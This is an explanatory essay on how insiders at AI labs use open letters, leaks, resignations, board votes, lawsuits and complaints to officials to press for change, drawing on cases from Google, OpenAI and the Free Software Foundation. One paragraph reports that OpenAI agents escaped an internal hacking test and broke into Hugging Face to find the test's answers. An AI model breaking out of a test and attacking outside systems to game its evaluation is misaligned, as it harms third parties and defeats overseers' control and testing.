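# Public criticism and formal action as ways for insiders to hold AI labs to account

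## The routes open to an insider, and what counts as a change

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A lab's founders, funders, directors and staff sometimes conclude that it is acting dangerously or dishonestly, and some try to change it. They have written open letters, given documents to journalists, resigned in public, voted out a chief executive, sued, and complained to state and federal officials. People disagree about how much any of this achieves, and some argue that formal action changes organisations while criticism does not.

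An insider here is a founder, director, employee, former employee or early donor of the organisation in dispute. Customers, rivals and campaign groups are outsiders, though they often use the same routes. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) describes the work of one such group, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The coalition has pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of US stock markets, to demand fuller disclosure before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

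### Criticism and formal action

Public criticism means open letters, press disclosures and public resignations. Nobody has a legal duty to answer them. When they work, they make it harder for a lab to continue on its present course, because recruits hesitate, legislators ask questions, and executives spend weeks on the dispute. Formal action means a board vote, a lawsuit or a complaint to a public authority, and it starts a procedure that can end in a binding decision.

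| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | What the decision-maker can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter or petition | Anyone; staff have the most leverage | The lab's managers | Nothing binding on the lab; managers may concede or stay silent |
| Press disclosure | Anyone with information | The lab's managers | As above |
| Public resignation | Employees, executives, directors | The lab's managers | As above |
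| Board vote | Directors; everyone else can only lobby them | A majority of the directors | Dismissal of the chief executive, a halt to a deal, a new policy |
| Lawsuit | A person with standing | A judge, sometimes with a jury | Compensation, or an order to do or stop something |
| Complaint to a state attorney general | Anyone | The attorney general, then a court if the state sues | The attorney general can demand documents and negotiate terms; the court can impose penalties and orders |
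| Complaint to another regulator | Usually anyone | The agency's officials | Whatever its statute allows, such as fines or disclosure |

Every formal route depends on someone else's decision. A director needs the votes of colleagues, all of whom owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and, in a charity, for its purpose. A person who sues needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, and disapproval alone is not enough to have it. An attorney general, the chief law officer of a US state, supervises charities and can sue on the public's behalf, but may decide not to act on a complaint. The attorney general also needs a court to impose a penalty. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, is a request to a San Francisco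 court, which may refuse it.

Critics who go public don't need anyone's approval, though they may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise an employer or former employer. They also risk retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or another penalty for raising a concern. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that two Google employees made this accusation in April 2019. Their organising had included a walkout of some 20,000 staff.

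A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The term covers both formal action and public criticism. The same memo is a formal complaint if it goes to a regulator and public criticism if it goes to a newspaper. A private conversation with a manager is neither, and usually leaves no record.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

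The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the classic account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, a political party or a state deteriorates, its members can leave (exit) or try to repair it through complaint, protest or proposal (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, leads members to put off leaving and spend longer arguing. Managers take a complaint more seriously from someone who might leave, but when leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most forcefully are often the first to go.

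Hirschman's idea of voice included both petitions to management and appeals to a higher authority, so the dispute over criticism and formal action is about two kinds of voice. His distinction between voice and exit, or leaving, still clarifies several of the routes. A public resignation combines exit with voice, but the employee can then no longer threaten to leave. A former employee who sues uses voice after exit. Under a non-disparagement agreement, the employee leaves on condition of silence, which separates exit from voice.

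### Four questions to ask of a case

Reports of victory are hard to compare unless one asks the same things of each:

- What did the insiders ask for?
- What changed: nothing, words, a decision or conduct?
- Who can enforce the change?
- Did it still hold a year later?

The original wording of the request matters because organisers and companies both tend to redescribe it afterwards. "Words" covers statements, promises and new sets of principles. A decision is an identifiable act by someone with authority, such as a vote or a signed settlement. Conduct is what the staff and the systems do from then on.

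Years can pass between a decision that requires a change and the change itself. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems, most of them brought by people outside the organisations involved. One was over a formula that Idaho used to set budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The plaintiffs won a settlement in 2017 that obliged the state to replace the formula, but the state had still not finished replacing it in 2026.

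A change is enforceable if some identifiable person or body can go to court, or use a power of their own, when the organisation goes back on it. Enforceability doesn't guarantee compliance. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, a US face recognition company, but Pi and colleagues found that it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it lies outside their jurisdiction. A company may also keep a promise that nobody can enforce, because keeping it takes little money or effort.

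The one-year mark is a convention. It leaves time for press attention to fade and for a company to reverse itself quietly, but many lawsuits last far longer. The fourth question cannot yet be answered for cases less than a year old.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Even with all four answers, it may be unclear what produced the change, because insiders and their allies rarely use one route at a time. Character.AI, which offers conversational chatbots, restricted minors' access to its chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, while lawsuits over harm to teenagers were still undecided. Pi and colleagues rightly count this as a structural change, but no one can tell from the sequence of events which pressure was necessary.

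An even clearer example came in May 2025, when OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that the decision followed conversations with civic leaders and discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Fortune (2025). His account can be cited as evidence for the influence of either public campaigning or legal power.

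The people best placed to know what caused a change also have reasons to slant their accounts. Admitting that they yielded could encourage more petitions, so companies tend to deny it or describe the change as their own idea. Executives may also find it more comfortable to credit consultation than fear of a lawsuit. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, to claim credit. The headline on Bracy's article, for example, includes the claim to have "got California to intervene". She may be right, but California's attorney general had legal powers over OpenAI's charity whether or not a coalition wrote to him, and the headline is not enough to establish how much the letters mattered.

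Pi and colleagues found their cases through academic studies, news coverage and a public database of AI incidents, which they searched with terms such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They acknowledge that this method favours high-profile disputes over quiet ones. The bias could make insiders look more or less successful than they are, because a database would have no record of a researcher who privately persuades a manager to delay a product, or of one whose manager ignores the request. Success rates from these cases would therefore mean little, and the useful comparisons are between cases where the details are known.

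A close match between a demand and a change is some evidence that one caused the other, as is a short interval between them. Internal documents are stronger evidence, but they usually become public because somebody has sued. A petition that frightened a board may leave only a press release, so the historical record favors lawsuits regardless of how well they work.

### Google's advisory council of 2019

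A short-lived committee at Google shows how the questions apply. On 26 March 2019, Walker (2019) announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that eight outsiders would advise the company on hard cases under its AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

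On 1 April a group of employees published a letter calling on Google to remove James, citing her views on transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Reported signature counts differ, partly because people kept signing and partly because outsiders signed too. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported almost a thousand signatories that day, including academics and people from other technology companies. The extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) has the byline "2,476 Googlers", and Common Dreams (2019) reported nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside supporters. Google closed the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

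The insiders asked Google to remove one member, James, and Google instead closed the whole council. The insiders had also argued in their letter for putting representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions about AI. Google responded only by saying it would "find different ways of getting outside opinions", and nobody could enforce even that. Google had been free to create the council and to close it, and could have appointed another one with James on it the following week. It did not, and the council was still closed a year later, although keeping it closed required no further action.

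It is harder to say whether Google's conduct changed. Bryson (2019), a member of the council, thought its end was a real loss. She wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the Google staff she spoke to seemed deeply worried by face recognition, and that the members were to spend a full day testing a draft policy on it at their first meeting, which never took place. But the council could only advise, and several of the dozen experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* doubted that such a body could have restrained the company at all. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness wanted a group with authority to refuse projects. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, concluded that "direct organizing works".

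The timing strongly suggests that the petition was a major cause of the closure. Google said the council could not function "in the current environment", a phrase that does not mention the petition and could cover almost any cause. In the same few days, one invited member had declined to serve and outside advocates had joined the criticism, as Time reported. According to the Vox report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, the presence of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, had also revived an internal quarrel about military uses of AI. The petition alone does not explain why Google closed the whole council when the signatories had objected to one member. A plausible explanation is that closure spared executives from having to side publicly with either James or their staff, but Google has never confirmed this.

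### OpenAI's legal form and the incident of July 2026

Google's employees worked for a conventional company, in which managers answer to a board and the board answers to shareholders. OpenAI has a different legal form, which determines the formal routes available there. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk, one of the founders, left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 the organisation created a for-profit arm to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could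 hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board dismissed Altman under this structure in November 2023.

OpenAI's present structure dates from 28 October 2025 and followed negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at the outset, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors 47%. The Foundation controls the Group through special rights to appoint every director and to replace them at any time. Bracy notes that these rights come from a separate class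 of stock, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

The people who hold this formally strong power would largely be using it on themselves, because seven of the eight Foundation directors whom OpenAI lists, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI undertook to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. The Foundation still controlled the company in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the value of its holdings at the end of 2025 at about $167 billion. A stock market listing may come next. OpenAI filed confidential papers for one in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing, according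 to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, and on 26 August it and two independent research firms published technical reports (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state's lawsuit says that hundreds of agents carried out the attack over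 about two and a half days, and calls it foreseeable. To support the claim of danger, the state's lawyers quote current and former OpenAI employees who had warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

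## Open letters and petitions by staff

Employees of AI labs keep writing open letters partly because the method worked at Google in 2018, when staff persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract. Attempts in 2026 to repeat that success mostly failed.

### How a letter puts pressure on an employer

Open letters and petitions put pressure on a lab because of what the signatories might do next. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, borrows a definition from labour economics in which a side has bargaining power if it can impose losses on the other by disagreeing and can withstand its own. Staff at an AI lab can impose losses by leaving, since skilled researchers are hard to replace, a lab cannot run with very few staff, and rivals will usually hire those who leave. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with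 their feet". In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

An open letter gives managers a rough count of the employees who might resign. Before a letter circulates, objectors cannot tell how many colleagues agree with them, and executives hear only scattered complaints. The count is unreliable because signing takes a minute and most signatories stay in their jobs whatever happens. Resignations make the count more credible, so even a few can matter more than the lost work alone would suggest.

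Open letters also let outsiders learn about disputes. Customers may not hear of a contract until staff object to it, and journalists can easily report a letter with a thousand signatures. Belfield argues that public opinion matters more to Google, which needs ordinary people to use its services, than to Palantir, a data analysis company that sells mainly to large clients.

The rank of the signatories may matter more than their number. Alex Turner, a research scientist who organised against military contracts at Google DeepMind in 2026, thought Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit but would care about losing a few stars, or even one. He also thought large coalitions were easy to break, because an employer can offer the most senior members a retention bonus, and the others, no longer sure who is still committed, stay in their jobs.

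When staff write to a government, they are asking for something their employer cannot grant, so a threat to leave is irrelevant. Instead, they offer officials their expertise and inside knowledge. Executives may sign too. In 2025, former OpenAI employees were among those who wrote to two attorneys general asking them to stop the company's restructuring. In July 2026, staff of several labs asked the US government for help in slowing AI development if that became necessary.

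### Project Maven and the pledge on weapons

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The public learned of it in March 2018. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, workers leaked information to the media, then signed an open letter after the reports appeared.

About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They made up a little under 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. They asked him to cancel a military contract and to adopt and enforce a policy that Google would never build technology for warfare. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen people resigned and more than 1,000 academics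 signed a supporting petition.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ran out in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

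The signatories had won much of what they wanted, although Google let the contract lapse instead of cancelling it, and its pledge was narrower than a refusal to build technology for warfare. Software that sorts drone footage for human analysts is arguably not a weapon, so Google could perhaps have reconciled Maven itself with the new principles. But the company did change its conduct. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion that Greene's division had been pursuing. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. The second reason makes it harder to tell how much Google gave up because of its principles.

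The Pentagon's programme continued without Google. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted more than six years, although nobody outside the company could enforce it. Google removed it on 4 February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The employees who had pressured Google into making the pledge had no say in its removal. In *Responsible AI*, the post that accompanied the change, Google described reviewing and updating its policies as its normal practice. Hassabis, who co-wrote the post, later defended the revision by saying that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments.

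The letter was still affecting Google's relationship with the Pentagon eight years later, which its organisers may not have intended. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from a military contract in 2018.

### The Google walkout

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out in protest at the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week earlier the press had reported that Google gave a senior executive a $90 million exit package after finding a complaint of sexual misconduct against him credible. The walkout was a brief strike, but its organisers published a list of demands, as a staff letter might. The first was an end to forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims, so that employment contracts would no longer oblige staff to take these claims to a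 private arbitrator instead of a court. The organisers also wanted equal pay and opportunity, a public report on harassment, a better way to report misconduct, and an employee representative on the board.

A week later Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. In February 2019 it said it would stop requiring arbitration in any dispute with its own employees. Belfield writes, more cautiously than the organisers, that the walkout "contributed to" this change. The timing supports him, since the demand was at the top of the list and Google began to concede it within a week. Google did not appoint an employee to the board. Alphabet had about 94,000 employees at the time, so even allowing for the contractors in the count of participants, a much larger share took part than had signed the Maven letter.

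The end of forced arbitration was more durable than the weapons pledge because it gave individual Google employees a legal right to take complaints to court, whether or not managers still supported the policy. A federal law enacted in March 2022 lets anyone alleging sexual harassment or assault refuse arbitration, so Google can no longer reverse that part of the change.

In August 2018 Google employees discovered Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two of the organisers complained in the email circulating it that objecting to one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

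### "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published a letter about their freedom to speak. They called on companies developing advanced AI to accept four principles:

- Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, enforce none already made, and take away no pay or shares because of such criticism.
- Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
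- Allow current and former staff to discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

This letter carried little threat of departures. Most of the named signatories had already left OpenAI, and the four current employees who signed, at a company of more than a thousand, did so anonymously. Its value lay in informing outsiders, but Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering few details. The one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's criticism is a little unfair, as it acknowledged, because the signatories were complaining that their contracts stopped them from giving details.

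OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also had a hotline for anonymous concerns, but it did not adopt the four principles. The company had begun to remove the harshest terms from its exit agreements the month before, after Vox reported on them, so the press deserves more credit than the letter for progress on the first demand. Part of the second demand became enforceable law in California in 2025, when the state required large AI developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks.

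### The 2026 letters on military AI

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon gave the company until 27 February to agree to its terms. As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing both uses.

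The number of signatories rose quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on the day of the deadline. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total eventually approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This was still a small share of staff. Alphabet now has about 190,000 employees, so Google's signatories made up less than half of one per cent. Nearly 100 people signed at OpenAI, which employs several thousand.

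The organisers had identified a weakness in the Maven campaign, which was that Google's rivals took over the work. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused, the Pentagon would have had far less choice. But a joint refusal fails as soon as one company agrees to do the work. On 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Altman had said earlier that week that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. He was already negotiating at the time, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of a report in The Atlantic.

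#### OpenAI's amended contract

The following week, OpenAI was renegotiating the deal to add explicit prohibitions on domestic surveillance, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Altman conceded that the original agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new wording, printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this covered tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sources. This mattered because US agencies can lawfully buy such data and have AI systems analyse it, so a ban on unlawful surveillance alone would have left a large gap. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services.

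OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet signed the revised contract on 3 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Two months later Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He warned that OpenAI had published only a small portion of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

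This amendment is the closest any of the 2026 letters came to success, although the signatories had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands and got only better terms on one of their two subjects. Only the parties to the contract can enforce those terms, and the word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon some leeway. The letter was also only one source of pressure. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had resigned. Altman's remark about how the deal looked suggests that public embarrassment mattered at least as much as fear of losing staff.

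#### Google's classified contract

More than 100 Google employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on the use of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Turner, who organised the letter, puts the final number of signatories at about 250. In March Dean joined more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, which had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and cancelled its contracts. The New York Times reported that some officials took the brief as a sign that Google might back out of military work again, so the signatories may have delayed a deal.

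On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported a new letter in which hundreds of AI researchers asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's systems out of classified defence work. The letter had about 600 signatures at first and about 1,000 a week later, roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce. By the second count, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Managers told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the US military, but according to one DeepMind researcher, they did not explicitly acknowledge the contract.

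Several specialists quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said Google's terms with the Pentagon were weaker than OpenAI's. The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the Pentagon took on no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Google gave up any right to veto lawful operations and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

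Turner had meanwhile written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight as an alternative that Google might accept, and refined it with advice from specialists in military and surveillance law. Under the proposal, Google would have insisted on human control over each use of force and barred the use of its AI to profile people in bulk. A panel of seven senior employees, two of them from the cloud division, would have reviewed defence contracts, with any delay limited to ten days. Over lunch, Turner suggested that Dean lead the panel, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the document. Turner says their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but told him to expect no answer for months, and the two senior staff stopped replying. He learned of the contract late one night through a group chat, and resigned.

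This is one participant's account, and Turner has deliberately left out most of what people told him in private. An outsider cannot tell whether Google's managers considered his plan and rejected it or simply ignored it. In the company's favour, he mentions that in February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Google's procedures could evidently still stop a project that was plainly about weapons. They are less useful when the Pentagon has a general licence, because Google will not necessarily know what it does with Gemini.

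Staff had less leverage than in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had also learned from Maven and had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder. Some employees did not know the letter existed. At least a dozen people resigned in 2018, but Turner knew of only one other person who left over the 2026 contract.

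Refusing had also become riskier. Google could see that Anthropic was fighting in court to remove a label that threatened its business with every defence contractor. In 2018 the Pentagon had let Google leave without any such penalty.

### A request to the US government

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it. They worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them, and wrote that the world had no way to slow progress across all the leading labs at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for such a slowdown.

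*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists lab leaders among the signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their names gave the statement authority, but they also show how little it resembled the Maven letter. Anthropic had published much the same argument the month before. Staff who signed were agreeing with at least some of their employers, and took less risk than those who had opposed military contracts.

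The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and reported that they wanted only the ability to pause later. They had a respectable reason for turning to the government, since a lab that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and only an outside body could check that all the labs had slowed down together. Even so, signatories with authority over some of the world's largest AI projects did not commit their own companies to anything.

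The signatories named no agency, budget or date, so it would be hard to tell whether the government had granted their request. Officials could claim that a research grant or a round of talks counted as support for an international effort. The administration had already shown that it could delay individual products. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of a model after officials raised concerns. Those decisions were made one company at a time, under few published rules, while the signatories wanted a system that would apply to every lab.

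### The Free Software Foundation, 2021

Nonprofit organisations are not always more vulnerable to criticism than companies, even though they depend on goodwill. One example is the Free Software Foundation, a US charity that campaigns for software anyone may use, study and change. Its founder, Richard Stallman, resigned as president and director in September 2019 after an outcry over emails in which he discussed an allegation of sexual assault against the late computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In March 2021 he announced that he was back on the board.

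Within days, critics published an open letter calling for the entire board to be removed and for Stallman to lose all leadership positions. About 3,000 people and 60 organisations signed, including at least one former director of the foundation. Most signatories were outsiders by the definition used here, although many had spent years writing free software. Stallman's supporters replied with their own letter, which more individuals signed.

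The criticism hurt the foundation. Red Hat, a large software company, stopped funding it, one director resigned, and three senior managers, including the executive director, said they would leave. The board added a seat for a staff representative. But in April it defended its decision to bring Stallman back, and he was still a director a year later.

The foundation's directors answered to almost none of the critics who had signed. The directors and a small group of voting members chose the board, and most of the critics did not work for the foundation. The rival letter also gave the directors reason to think they would keep many supporters. In addition, the critics had asked the directors to remove themselves, which only the directors could do.

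### Why some letters succeed

A shortage of skilled staff cannot fully explain Google's concessions in 2018. In June that year, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also wrote letters about their companies' dealings with the US immigration and border agencies. They were in the same favourable job market, but Belfield lists these disputes among those that activists had not clearly won.

The share of staff who take part seems to matter. About 20% of Google's workforce joined the walkout and 5% signed the Maven letter, compared with 0.5% for the letter of April 2026. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in November 2023 unless the board reinstated Altman, which it did within days. But there is no obvious threshold. Fewer than 3% of Google's staff signed the petition that preceded the closure of its advisory council in 2019. In 2018 only 50 researchers threatened to boycott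 KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected link to autonomous weapons. According to Belfield, the university soon clarified that it would not work on them.

Specific demands help less than one might expect. The critics of the Free Software Foundation made very clear demands, and Turner gave Google draft contract language. But specific demands do make the result easier to judge. Everyone could see whether Google had renewed the Maven contract, while people still disagree about how much OpenAI's amended terms are worth.

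The cost of giving way explains more. Press reports in 2018 valued the Maven contract at about $9 million, a trivial sum for Google, though executives had hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. Pi and colleagues contrast it with Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Employees campaigned against Nimbus for years, but the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services, and the company eventually dismissed some of the protesters. Pi and colleagues conclude that an institution's calculation of costs can be at least as decisive as the visibility of a protest. They also found that disputes ended quickly where identifiable people had already suffered harm and a cheap alternative was available. The Maven protesters won without any such victims, which suggests that a company can be persuaded to act on a hypothetical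 harm if the cost is low enough.

Google's withdrawal from JEDI fits this explanation less well, because the contract was worth up to a thousand times as much as Maven. But Google gave up only a chance to win it against stronger competitors. In April 2026, by contrast, Google had a deal within reach, and the government had just punished another company for refusing.

Competitors willing to take the work can limit what a staff campaign achieves and give managers an argument against it. Google's employees won in 2018, but the Pentagon soon had other companies analysing its drone footage. By 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Google's managers could tell their staff that refusing the terms would hurt the company a great deal and deprive the military of very little.

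## Press disclosures and public resignations

Most people who sign a staff letter keep their jobs and hope to persuade their managers. Insiders who go to the press, or who resign and publicly explain why, have usually given up on persuading managers and are addressing people outside the organisation. Some disclose a document or fact that was not public, such as a clause in a contract. Others give their opinion of the organisation as they leave and may reveal nothing new.

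Outsiders can check a fact, so when a journalist asks a company about a contract clause, its managers have to deny that it exists, defend it or remove it. They can respond to an opinion by agreeing in general terms and changing nothing. Disclosing facts should therefore get more specific results than voicing opinions, and in the best-known cases it mostly has. But this may be partly because people who disclose facts have often complained about things that an organisation could easily fix.

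### Who applies the pressure

The effect of a disclosure or a resignation depends on who hears about it and what they can withhold.

Much of a researcher's pay at an AI lab is equity, a share in the company's value. When the press reports that a lab can take this equity back, candidates comparing offers learn of it and can go elsewhere. Current staff learn of it too, and they may have known no more about the terms than the public did.

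Customers can leave in large numbers if switching is easy. In January 2017 more than 200,000 people deleted their Uber accounts after the company kept offering rides during a taxi strike at a New York airport. A charity's donors have similar power, and they lose nothing by giving to another charity instead.

Investors can sometimes force out a chief executive, but they want the company to make money, and a critic may want changes that would reduce its profits. News that a lab is developing its products too fast may not alarm shareholders the way a harassment scandal does.

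Lawmakers can hold hearings and pass statutes. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave the company's internal research to the press, testified to a Senate committee within weeks of the first news stories about it. However, legislators' attention is easier to get than their votes, and a warning may come when they have no time to act on it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company and promising never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested equity, which they had already earned by working there. For many of them, that equity was worth more than everything else they owned.

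Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he believed this would cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He said so on an internet forum popular with AI researchers.

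On 17 May Vox published an account of the terms. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision a mistake and said he was embarrassed by it and had not known about it. On 22 May Vox reported that Altman's signature was on incorporation papers that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity, and that senior executives had signed letters warning individuals that they could lose theirs. The documents also showed that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign and could bar former staff from the occasional sales where they could exchange equity for cash.

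On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI began telling former employees it was releasing them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual. It also said it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept both his equity and his freedom to speak. In June, the company said former staff could take part in equity sales on the same terms as current staff.

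The documents Vox obtained seem to have mattered a great deal. Altman's first statement addressed the equity but left the non-disparagement agreement in place for those who had signed it. Once Vox had the documents, he could no longer present the terms as an oversight by people far below him. Some whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's contracts, but only in July, after the company had released former staff from the agreement.

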